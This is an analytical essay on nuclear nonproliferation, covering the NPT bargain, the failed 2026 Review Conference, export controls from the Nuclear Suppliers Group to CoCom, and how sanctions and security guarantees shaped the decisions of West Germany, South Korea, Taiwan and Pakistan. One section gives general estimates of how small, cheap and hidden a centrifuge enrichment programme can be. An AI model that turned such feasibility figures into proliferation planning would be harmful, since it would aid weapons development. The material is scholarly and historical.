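A government that thinks the bomb is wrong and one that merely fears an arms race with its neighbour will sign the same treaty, so it is hard to tell a norm from self-interest. The two motives would lead to different choices if a neighbour armed. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan sped up its own programme, but Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, which had less to fear from India, joined the NPT in 1979. This suggests that the norm held where rivalry was weak. Coe and Vaynman's theory depends on most states complying willingly, so it does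 not conflict with Robichaud's account of the majority. The two accounts differ about the few states with both the means and a strong motive to build a bomb.

### The case against the treaty

India took part in the negotiations but refused to sign the treaty. In 1965 it had backed a UN resolution calling for "an acceptable balance" of obligations between states with the bomb and states without. India thought the treaty lacked this balance because it imposed inspections and a ban on states without the bomb and asked those with it only to negotiate. The cut-off date also favored China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962. China tested its bomb a little over two years before the cut-off and so became a lawful nuclear power, while India can join only by disarming. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became India's foreign minister that year, called this system "nuclear apartheid".

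The record on disarmament gave critics more to complain about. The superpowers' arsenals kept growing for about 16 years after the treaty came into force. Robichaud counts 57,000 American and Soviet weapons at the end of the Cold War. The world total has since fallen to about 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear states are still modernising their forces. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Verdier goes further and says that Washington and Moscow never kept their promise to disarm.

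Arab states object above all to the treatment of Israel, which never joined the treaty. In 1969 President Nixon stopped pressing Israel to sign, on the understanding that it would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one. Work by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller shows that after the United States failed to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa from getting nuclear weapons, it tried to keep them from testing or displaying the weapons. This limited the damage to the treaty, but it also let friends of the United States keep arsenals as long as they kept them hidden.

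In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule that customers must have safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and left the other eight and its weapons outside them. It gained much of the civil trade that the treaty's members had received for giving up the bomb.

Frustration with all this produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. It bans the weapons for everyone. More than 70 states have joined, but none of them has nuclear weapons or relies on American nuclear protection.

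Defenders of the NPT reply that the states denied the bomb gain too. Mexico is safer if Brazil has no bomb, whether or not the United States disarms. No treaty that disarmed the superpowers was on offer in 1968, so rejecting the unequal one would probably have led to more nuclear states. In Verdier's model, two neighbours that both stay out of an arms race are each better off by c, before counting any reduction in the risk of war.

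This is a strong reply for Mexico or Sweden but a weak one for India, whose main rival was allowed to stay armed under the treaty. Pakistan and Iran can make the same complaint about neighbours or rivals that never signed. The treaty offers most to states whose enemies are also bound by it, and little to those in the most danger.

### Permanent extension and North Korea's exit

Article X required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Some developing countries preferred fixed periods, because they could then have pressed the five to disarm by threatening to let the treaty lapse. In May 1995 they gave up that leverage, and the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. In exchange, the five agreed to disarmament principles and regular reviews, and the conference passed a resolution calling for a Middle East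 free of weapons of mass destruction. Members have argued ever since about whether the five have honoured that deal.

North Korea had already invoked the right to leave. It gave notice in March 1993, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). It suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. Members have never formally settled whether it is still in the treaty, and the usual count of 191 members includes it. North Korea had received nuclear help and training as a member, so its exit showed that a state could use the treaty to get closer to a bomb and then leave.

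### The 2026 Review Conference

Members review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it occupies. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

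In 2026, the immediate obstacle to consensus was a dispute over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and also objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on safeguarded Iranian nuclear plants. Seeing no consensus, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward.

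The document would have required little of the five in any case. The first draft had called for a successor to the last US-Russian arms treaty and had stated that extending the NPT indefinitely did not mean that anyone could keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final version omitted both passages, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The five still act as a cartel, at least in resisting disarmament commitments. Flatoff and Kimball report that they worked together to remove specific commitments while attacking one another's nuclear policies in public.

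The treaty remains legally in force, and its next review is due in 2031. But Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear states afterwards that they were wrong to assume others would keep honouring their obligations if the five did not honour their own.

### The end of US-Russian limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the old limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good* (2026, in Russian). China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing, told the Review Conference that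 it had no interest in such talks.

*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. They also repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but a declaration of this kind does not limit anyone's weapons.

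### Which promises mattered

The promise of disarmament failed early, but states kept joining the treaty. Membership rose from 46 to 91 by 1975, while the superpowers were adding warheads. The promise gave governments a respectable reason to sign an unequal treaty, but so many joined after it failed that very few can have been relying on it for their safety. Because the five broke it, they now find it hard to get members to agree to anything stricter.

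Help with nuclear energy mattered to countries that had reactors or planned to build them, and West Germany and Japan were very unlikely to sign a treaty that denied them a civil nuclear industry. But only about 30 countries have nuclear power stations today, so this can't be why most of the others stay in the treaty.

Restraint by neighbours better explains why states joined. Argentina and Brazil, longtime rivals with nuclear programmes, stayed out of the treaty for decades. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's plants. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The five nuclear powers had not disarmed by then, but Argentina and Brazil had become much less afraid of each other.

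Superpower protection and pressure probably mattered most to the states most able to build a bomb. These states were few, but a West German or Japanese bomb could have led many others to reconsider. Poland, Hungary and Moscow's other allies stayed in the treaty after the Soviet bloc collapsed, so fear of Moscow does not fully explain their membership. Most of them then joined NATO, however, and so exchanged one nuclear protector for another.

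The partnership behind this part of the bargain has weakened. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how Russia and China went from helping to restrain Iran and North Korea to shielding them. It also describes how the United States damaged trust by abandoning the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and later bombing Iran's nuclear sites. No state has followed North Korea out of the treaty, though any member can leave with three months' notice.

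## How much did controls on nuclear exports slow the spread?

The NPT forbids most of its members from building a bomb but lets them buy civil nuclear technology, much of which is also useful for weapons. The countries that sell this technology have therefore tried since the 1970s to agree on what they will sell and to whom. Their controls slowed some programmes but stopped very few. It is hard to tell how much delay the controls caused, because several of the countries that faced the strictest ones were also bad at running large technical projects.

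### Lists, licences and promises

Under export controls, a government publishes a list of goods, and anyone who wants to sell a listed item abroad must apply for a licence, naming the customer and the intended use. Officials can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions.

The basic nuclear list, called the trigger list, covers items designed specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and their fuel. Selling one of them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes further conditions in the guidelines that the main suppliers agreed in 1975. The buyer's government must promise to guard its purchase, not to use it for a nuclear explosion, and not to pass it on without similar assurances. It also needs the seller's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent in an imported plant.

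Weapons programmes also need ordinary industrial goods, which officials call dual-use goods. A British official explained in 1979 that treating every such sale as sinister would penalise British exporters, but accepting every reasonable explanation would let some goods reach a weapons plant. Since 1992 the suppliers have kept a separate list of dual-use goods.

Many governments add a catch-all clause, which forbids the sale of anything, listed or not, if they have reason to believe it will help a weapons programme. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who once advised the State Department, points out in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that these clauses help only after somebody has discovered the programme, and only if most governments agree that its purpose is military.

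### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor before the IAEA existed, and no inspectors watched it. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*.

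That August Kissinger decided to bring the main suppliers together in secret. He invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. France mattered most, because it exported nuclear technology, had not signed the NPT, and would probably keep the Japanese and West Germans away if it refused to join. French officials feared that poorer countries would see the group as a "cartel". Kissinger won them over by promising that the group would act only by consensus.

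This promise limited what the group could do. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards, which would require a customer to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, not only the one it was buying, but France would not agree. Without that rule, a country could run an imported reactor under inspection and an uninspected weapons plant elsewhere. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991, and Stewart argues that it became a working organisation only then.

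By 1991 inspectors were uncovering Iraq's secret weapons programme, much of it equipped by Western firms, and France had decided to join the NPT. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards and the dual-use list. Members also began telling one another which licences they had refused, so that a customer turned down in one country could not quietly try another. The group has since grown to 48 governments. In 2008 it waived the full-scope rule for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

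### Fuel-making plants

The most dangerous nuclear sales of the 1970s involved plants that could make fissile material. Richard Cleary's chapter in Sokolski's volume covers three of these sales.

| Buyer and seller | Plant | What happened to the sale | What the buyer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, from France | Small reprocessing plant | South Korea cancelled it in December 1975 | Did not build a bomb |
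| Pakistan, from France | Reprocessing plant | France had cancelled it by 1978 | Enriched uranium instead |
| Brazil, from West Germany | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, with two to eight reactors | It went ahead under safeguards, but the enrichment method worked badly and Brazil put off the reprocessing plant indefinitely | Learned to enrich uranium in a secret programme |

The suppliers' guidelines called for "restraint" in such sales, but the group did not block them. Instead, the United States pressed the buyer or the seller, and it pressed South Korea much harder than West Germany, an ally it did not want to offend. Presidents Ford and Carter both failed to stop West Germany's deal with Brazil. But American pressure did change what suppliers would offer. France announced in 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, and West Germany did the same in 1977.

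Kemp thinks that export controls made plutonium harder to get but also gave reactor buyers a legitimate reason to want their own enrichment plants. To discourage plutonium production, suppliers promoted reactors that are poor at making it, and those reactors need enriched uranium. George Vest, an American official, had already noted a larger gap. He wrote in an assessment of the 1975 guidelines that they closed many loopholes but could not prevent "indigenous" development.

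### Pakistan, Khan and Iraq

Pakistan was working around the controls before France cancelled its plant. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, took designs and lists of suppliers home in the mid-1970s. Pakistan then began buying parts instead of whole plants. In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current and can drive centrifuge motors at high speed. Factories use similar equipment, and no nuclear export list covered inverters.

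With the suppliers' group inactive, Britain imposed its own export controls on inverters in 1978 and asked other governments to do the same. British officials listed five other countries that made suitable inverters and six more that might. They also listed countries that could probably make them if they wished, including Pakistan, which by then already had working centrifuges.

Khan later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, helped by European engineers and middlemen. Kemp doubts that this network spread the bomb as much as people assume. Iran and Libya had started centrifuge work before they dealt with Khan. Khan's drawings were incomplete and showed an advanced machine that was very hard to make, so Kemp thinks Pakistan might have moved faster with a simpler one, though nobody can test that. Kemp also argues, with better evidence, that buying from Khan exposed the buyers,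 because intelligence agencies were watching him. Most of what American intelligence knew about Libya's programme concerned its foreign purchases, and it knew little or nothing about the work inside the country.

In the 1980s Iraq got around the controls another way, by reviving electromagnetic separation, a uranium enrichment method from the Manhattan Project. A machine accelerates electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. The United States had abandoned the method as wasteful after the Second World War and published much of the design. Iraq could build most of the equipment without conspicuous imports, and Western governments were not looking for it. Inspectors uncovered the work only after the 1991 Gulf War. By then Iraq had made only small amounts of low-enriched uranium, so avoiding the controls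 this way had delayed it considerably.

Iraq was also buying centrifuge technology in Germany, with mixed results. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the firm H+H agreed to supply about 50 rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge, but could not make them to specification. The delay came from this manufacturing failure, not from a refused export licence.

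### How small a centrifuge programme can be

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the strongest case that export controls can only delay the spread of nuclear weapons. Kemp studied the history of centrifuges in about 20 countries and concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help or controlled materials.

The basic centrifuge is a Soviet design of the early 1950s. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on it as a prisoner of war, rebuilt it in Virginia between 1958 and 1960, and the US government published his reports. The government then tried to make centrifuge research secret throughout the West, but the reports were already in libraries. Centrifuge programmes followed in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil.

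According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's volume, the American and British centrifuge teams started in 1960 with little relevant experience and the sort of tools found in a college workshop. Neither had more than 15 technical staff, and each had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's team began with three people, never exceeded six, and took almost six years to get a working set of linked centrifuges. The programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production.

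Making centrifuges in quantity is easier. About 5,000 of them could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb of the more efficient type. A workshop making 20 a day would need 250 working days and perhaps 15 to 30 workers. The British hired milkmen for their assembly line and drove their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers. A German firm offered a similar centrifuge in 1959 for about $1,800 in 2012 money, so 5,000 would cost about $9 million, not including the building and pipework.

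Such plants are also easy to hide, because they use little electricity and give off almost nothing that a satellite could detect. The Soviet Union opened its first in 1957, and the United States learned of it about 34 years later, when Russian officials mentioned it.

On these figures, a competent team could have the uranium for a first bomb about four years after starting: two to develop the centrifuge, one to build the machines and one to run them. This excludes the time needed to mine the uranium, turn it into gas and design the weapon. Kemp's fastest teams also worked in two of the world's leading industrial countries and did not need to disguise their purchases. Their speed shows that the job is small, but it is weaker evidence of how fast an isolated government could do it. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and South Africa all began on their own and then turned to foreign suppliers, which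 suggests that even the simple machine was not easy for them to build.

### Why later programmes took longer

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that bomb programmes became slower and less successful as the technology aged. This suggests that technical difficulty was not the main obstacle, since older technology should be easier to master.

| Dedicated weapons projects | How many succeeded | Average time to a bomb |
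|---|---|---|
| Launched before 1970 | All | About 7 years |
| Launched since 1970 | 3 of 10 | About 17 years |

In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans (2012) blames this mainly on bad management, arguing that many recent programmes failed on their own. Building a bomb takes hundreds of specialists who are free to report problems and correct mistakes. Where institutions are weak, a ruler can override or threaten these specialists, promote favourites and set impossible deadlines. The scientists respond by hiding failures and cutting corners. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had detained the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar before putting him in charge of much of the enrichment work.

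The 17-year average is based on only three successes. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a weapons project. Hymans mostly follows an existing data set, but leaves out Argentina because he concluded from his own research that it never had one. A larger problem is that the NPT came into force in 1970, and supplier controls tightened soon afterwards. The later programmes had worse managers and also faced more obstacles, so comparing them with the earlier ones can't separate the two effects. Hymans gives nonproliferation efforts some of the credit, but not most of it.

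Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to, because Kemp measures how long a capable team needs for one machine, while Hymans measures how long governments took to get a whole weapon. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp agreed that a state must know how to run a research programme, and said that Libya and possibly Iraq did not. He added that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls seem most likely to have worked in this way, since a badly run programme may lose years over a missing part that a well-run one can replace in months.

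### CoCom and the Soviet Union

Nuclear suppliers mostly aimed their controls at small and middle powers. The closest precedent for controls on a great power is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom lasted from 1949 to 1994 and was never based on a treaty. Its lists covered computers, software, telecommunications and machine tools. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc had to ask the others for an exception.

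In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno (2025) draw three lessons from Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet Union. One is that the lists of controlled items grow. American officials began with products of military value, then moved to the know-how for making them. An influential Pentagon report of 1976 argued for controlling even commercial computers, because using them would raise the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still trying to restrict personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists meant more licence applications to decide and more firms with a reason to evade the controls.

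The Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted despite the controls. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal it from abroad. The Soviet Union also bought technology legally, since members approved thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. An American sale of machines for grinding precision ball bearings probably made Soviet missiles more accurate.

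Soviet industry was poor at using the technology it acquired. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and trying a new process risked missing them. At one chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. The Soviet Union's main family of mainframes copied IBM's System/360, which IBM announced in 1964, but the first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s and were already out of date. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did.

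Their own sources judged the controls more effective than this suggests. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports they call authoritative, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though he had run the Pentagon's controls and was therefore evaluating his own work.

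The Pentagon later calculated, from documents supplied by a Soviet defector, that the acquisition effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Although this is usually told as a failure of CoCom, it also implies that the Western equipment was useful to Soviet factories. The remaining lead was still considerable. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, a chip four to six years behind has a quarter to an eighth as many.

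The third lesson concerns allies. In the early 1980s, Western European firms had contracts to help build a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions and extended them to foreign companies. Margaret Thatcher, normally a close ally, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American order, and the embargo had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

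Cheating by one member also encouraged others to cheat. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. Together with the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, it supplied the machines, which Soviet shipyards used to make submarine propellers that were much harder for NATO to hear. These quarrels arose among countries that had a common enemy nearby and did at most a tenth of their trade with its bloc.

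### When denial bought time

Refusing to export an item delayed buyers most when it was large, specialised and available from only a few sellers. Pakistan could not replace a French reprocessing plant, but it could look for inverters in a dozen countries. Bonnie Jenkins, a former US under secretary of state for arms control, writes in The Steady State's *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* (2026) that controls work best when other suppliers adopt them too, and Britain's experience in 1978 supports this. The buyer's own abilities mattered as much, so the same restrictions could delay Iraq by years but would hardly have delayed Sweden.

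Governments often wasted the time that export controls gained them. When France cancelled Pakistan's plant, American intelligence thought the odds of a Pakistani bomb had fallen sharply. The United States cut off aid in 1979 after it discovered Pakistan's enrichment programme. Within weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in aid over two years in return for its help. Under President Reagan, Congress exempted Pakistan from the law that had stopped the aid. Pakistan kept enriching uranium and probably had the means to build a bomb by the late 1980s.

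Brazil's delay turned out better, though its suppliers deserve little credit. German enrichment technology worked so poorly that Brazil had to develop its own, and it made peace with Argentina over their nuclear programmes without having built a weapon. The West used its lead over the Soviet Union to keep developing new technology, so each machine the KGB stole was soon out of date. The United States had leverage over South Korea beyond refusing export licences. South Korea gave up the French plant mainly because it depended on American troops, which Washington had threatened to withdraw.

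## When did sanctions and security guarantees change a government's decision?

South Korea gave up its French plant under a kind of sanction, but much of what it stood to lose was a security guarantee, so this section discusses the two tools together. A guarantee gives an ally less reason to want a bomb and gives the guarantor something to take away. Economic sanctions rely on similar leverage, though a state can usually survive a trade embargo more easily than an invasion.

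### Laws that made penalties automatic

Before the mid-1970s the United States rarely punished anyone for seeking the bomb. Punishment required a president to start a quarrel, often with an ally, who could reasonably hope that he would decide against it. After India's test in 1974, Congress tried to remove that hope by writing penalties into law. The Symington Amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that traded in enrichment technology without accepting full safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 extended the cutoff to countries that traded in reprocessing technology and to any new state that exploded a nuclear device. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries without the bomb to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards if they wanted to keep buying American nuclear fuel and reactors.

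Presidents could still waive the penalties by certifying to Congress that American interests required it, but a waiver was a public decision that they had to defend. If a president did nothing, the offender now lost its aid, where earlier it would have faced no penalty.

### Why sanctions look weaker than they are

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that these laws prevented many nuclear programmes from starting. He combined data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 with his own list of American nonproliferation sanctions. In his theory, the threat of sanctions deters a government that believes the United States will carry it out and that has a lot to lose. He thinks the new laws and their first uses made the threat believable in the late 1970s. How much a country had to lose depended on its trade with the United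 States, American aid, and any American troops on its soil. Miller found that after 1976 the states most dependent on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons.

Sanctions rarely worked once a nuclear programme was under way. They succeeded in only three of the 22 cases that Miller counted in his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). But a low success rate is what one would expect if the threat of sanctions worked, because of a selection effect. States that fear sanctions never start a programme, so sanctions fall on the most determined states and those with the least to lose. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, compared this to speeding, where the number of tickets is a poor measure of how many drivers slow down to avoid a fine.

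Suppose that 100 states would build a bomb if nobody threatened them. In the first row of this table, 80 stop when threatened with sanctions, and three of the other 20 stop once sanctions begin. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Stop at the threat | Go on | Stop under sanctions | Success rate of imposed sanctions | Stopped in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat | 80 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 83 |
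| Even stronger threat | 90 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 91 |
| No threat, then surprise sanctions | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60 |

Someone who looked only at imposed sanctions would choose the third policy, which stops the fewest states.

By the same logic, imposed sanctions should work mainly on governments that have miscalculated. Miller describes two kinds of miscalculation. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the laws of the 1970s and did not expect punishment. Iraq and Iran expected American sanctions but faced much broader international ones.

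In real life nobody has a list of the 80 states, so the theory is hard to test. Some of them may have stopped for other reasons. If the NPT deterred half of them, sanctions policy stopped 43 states, but the visible success rate is still 15 per cent. Fuhrmann raised this problem because the treaty came into force only six years before the first of the sanctions laws. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s.

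Miller replied that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in place but the American laws had not yet been passed. He also noted that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started one since the late 1970s, though several other countries have. Supplier controls applied to both groups, so they would not explain the difference. This is his best argument, but the United States also protected its allies, so they had less need of a bomb as well as more to lose. His comparison with earlier years helps answer this objection, because many of the same allies had American protection before 1976 and some of them sought the bomb anyway.

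Macdonald also wanted more evidence of what the threatened governments were thinking, and Miller agreed that he had too little. Miller had relied largely on their actions, partly because few of their documents are available.

### West Germany

Some allies considered building nuclear weapons despite American protection. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites political scientist Gene Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American client states explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. West Germany was one of them, although it had a formal treaty, hundreds of thousands of American troops, and American nuclear weapons on its soil.

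Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that an ally in a dangerous place will want a bomb as insurance, because no protector can prove that it will still be willing to fight in 20 years. To stop the ally from building one, the protector has to threaten to leave if it does and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat won't work without the promise, because an ally that expects to lose its protection anyway has a strong reason to arm.

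West Germany promised its allies in 1954 not to produce nuclear weapons. President Kennedy told the British that if it broke this promise, he would consider "hauling out" of Europe, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. American intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could make enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

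In *Atomic Assurance*, Alexander Lanoszka (2018) doubts that threats decided the matter for West Germany, and shows how much it obtained before it signed the NPT. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, would carry out most of the checks, which eased West Germany's fear that Soviet inspectors would spy on its industry. The treaty would initially run for 25 years rather than indefinitely. The United States also accepted that a future European federation could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France belonged to it.

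Even then, the conservative chancellor, Kurt Kiesinger, did not sign. His finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, threatened to bring down the government over the treaty, and its opponents called it "a Versailles of cosmic dimension". Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, soon after he became chancellor. He did so because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, and Moscow regarded the treaty as a test of his sincerity. The Nixon administration was hardly pressing him to sign. According to one document that Lanoszka quotes, an "absence of pressure" calmed German resistance.

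Both accounts fit part of the evidence. Brandt chose when to sign the treaty for his own reasons, but in 1968 his adviser Egon Bahr asked whether West Germany could risk acting alone against its allies, and thought the only possible answer was no. Kiesinger told colleagues that in the end one could do nothing against a superpower, and complained that his country was "a virtual protectorate of the USA". West Germany's dependence limited its choices even when nobody was threatening it. German restraint also outlasted the fear of Moscow. When Germany reunited in 1990, it renounced nuclear weapons again.

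### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began with President Nixon's announcement in 1970 that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions there. That August the South Korean president, Park Chung-hee, set up two agencies to develop weapons, and by late 1972 physicists were working on a bomb design. The American nuclear weapons in South Korea had stayed, so Park seems to have judged American protection by the number of soldiers. Lanoszka thinks allies usually do, because troops would be in the fighting from the first day.

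The United States discovered South Korea's programme in late 1974. President Ford's officials threatened to stop financing the country's second large nuclear power station, and they pressed Canada and France not to supply sensitive equipment. The threat was serious because South Korea by then imported more than half its energy. In 1975 it joined the NPT and gave up the French plant. The case supports the broader argument in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) that a civil nuclear industry makes a government easier to punish.

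It is less clear how far Washington threatened the alliance itself. Several accounts describe threats to withdraw American protection, but they rely largely on interviews conducted decades later. Lanoszka found no document in which an American official told South Korea plainly that building a bomb would end the alliance. The closest is a note by the British ambassador in Seoul, whose American counterpart had told him of orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off all economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, Ford's officials reassured Park by no longer planning further troop cuts, and Ford had told him in person that American forces would stay.

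President Carter then undid much of this by announcing in 1977 that American ground troops would leave South Korea. He wanted Park to know that building a bomb would end the security relationship, but Park had less to fear from that threat if the troops were leaving anyway. South Korean ministers began to talk publicly about a national nuclear capability. One South Korean scientist asked the American ambassador for the same "nuclear umbrella" as Japan, and the astonished ambassador reported that South Korea already had one. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan. South Korean scientists were still running undeclared experiments with plutonium and uranium in the early 1980s, though these fell far short of a weapons programme.

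Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. It bought a Canadian reactor that could produce at least ten kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb or two, and then tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German firm. The United States got that sale cancelled in 1973. After more suspicious work was discovered, Henry Kissinger instructed the American ambassador not to "express satisfaction" with Taiwan's latest promise to stop, in case Taiwan's government thought the matter was closed.

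The Carter administration made Taiwan hand over its plutonium and shut down a secret enrichment programme in 1978. President Chiang Ching-kuo complained that the United States treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". In the 1980s Taiwan began building another laboratory that could separate plutonium. A senior scientist, Chang Hsien-yi, told the Americans about it and defected in 1988, and the United States forced Taiwan to close both the laboratory and the reactor.

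American pressure on Taiwan worked for more than 20 years, in that Taiwan never got a bomb. It worked because the United States had good spies and confronted Taiwan each time they found evidence of weapons work. The pressure did not persuade Taiwan's leaders that they could do without a bomb, and Washington's offers were unlikely to persuade them either, since the United States had moved its embassy from Taipei to Beijing in 1979.

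### What the statistics say about guarantees

Researchers have also tried to measure whether guarantees generally prevent proliferation. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined statistics for many countries with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that states with a guarantee were significantly less likely to move towards a bomb. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, used data from 1945 to 2012 and found that lasting cooperative commitments worked better than coercion, which could backfire.

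Lanoszka estimates that about 30 states have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945 and that more than half of them were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of the 14 NATO members other than the United States had considered a bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. These counts might suggest that American guarantees did little to discourage interest in nuclear weapons, but American allies were also richer and more technically advanced than most countries, and some shared a border with territory held by the Soviet army.

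The effect of security guarantees is hard to measure because countries in danger are the most likely both to get a guarantee and to want a bomb. Suppose that eight of ten states would seek nuclear weapons without a guarantee, but only four do with one. The guarantees halved the number. Yet if only two of ten states without guarantees seek weapons, comparing the two groups would suggest that guarantees double the risk. Statisticians can adjust for measurable threats, such as a powerful neighbour, but they cannot measure how frightened a government was.

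A guarantee also lets Washington put pressure on an ally, as it did in South Korea, so a statistical link does not show whether protection satisfied the ally or gave Washington leverage over it. Jeffrey Knopf, who edited a 2012 book of case studies on security assurances, distinguishes promises to defend a state from promises not to attack it. His contributors found that either kind could help, but seldom by itself. The distinction matters because the United States promised to defend its allies but usually offered its adversaries, at most, a promise not to attack them.

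### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan's prime minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb. American aid mattered to Pakistan, but not as much as India did. Miller thinks Pakistan might have decided differently if it had been offered a stronger formal alliance than the one it already had with the United States, but Washington did not offer one. Once Soviet troops were in Afghanistan, it offered aid with few conditions instead. Andrew Coe, who also reviewed Miller's book, says American policy failed because Pakistan expected to be rewarded whether or not it stopped.

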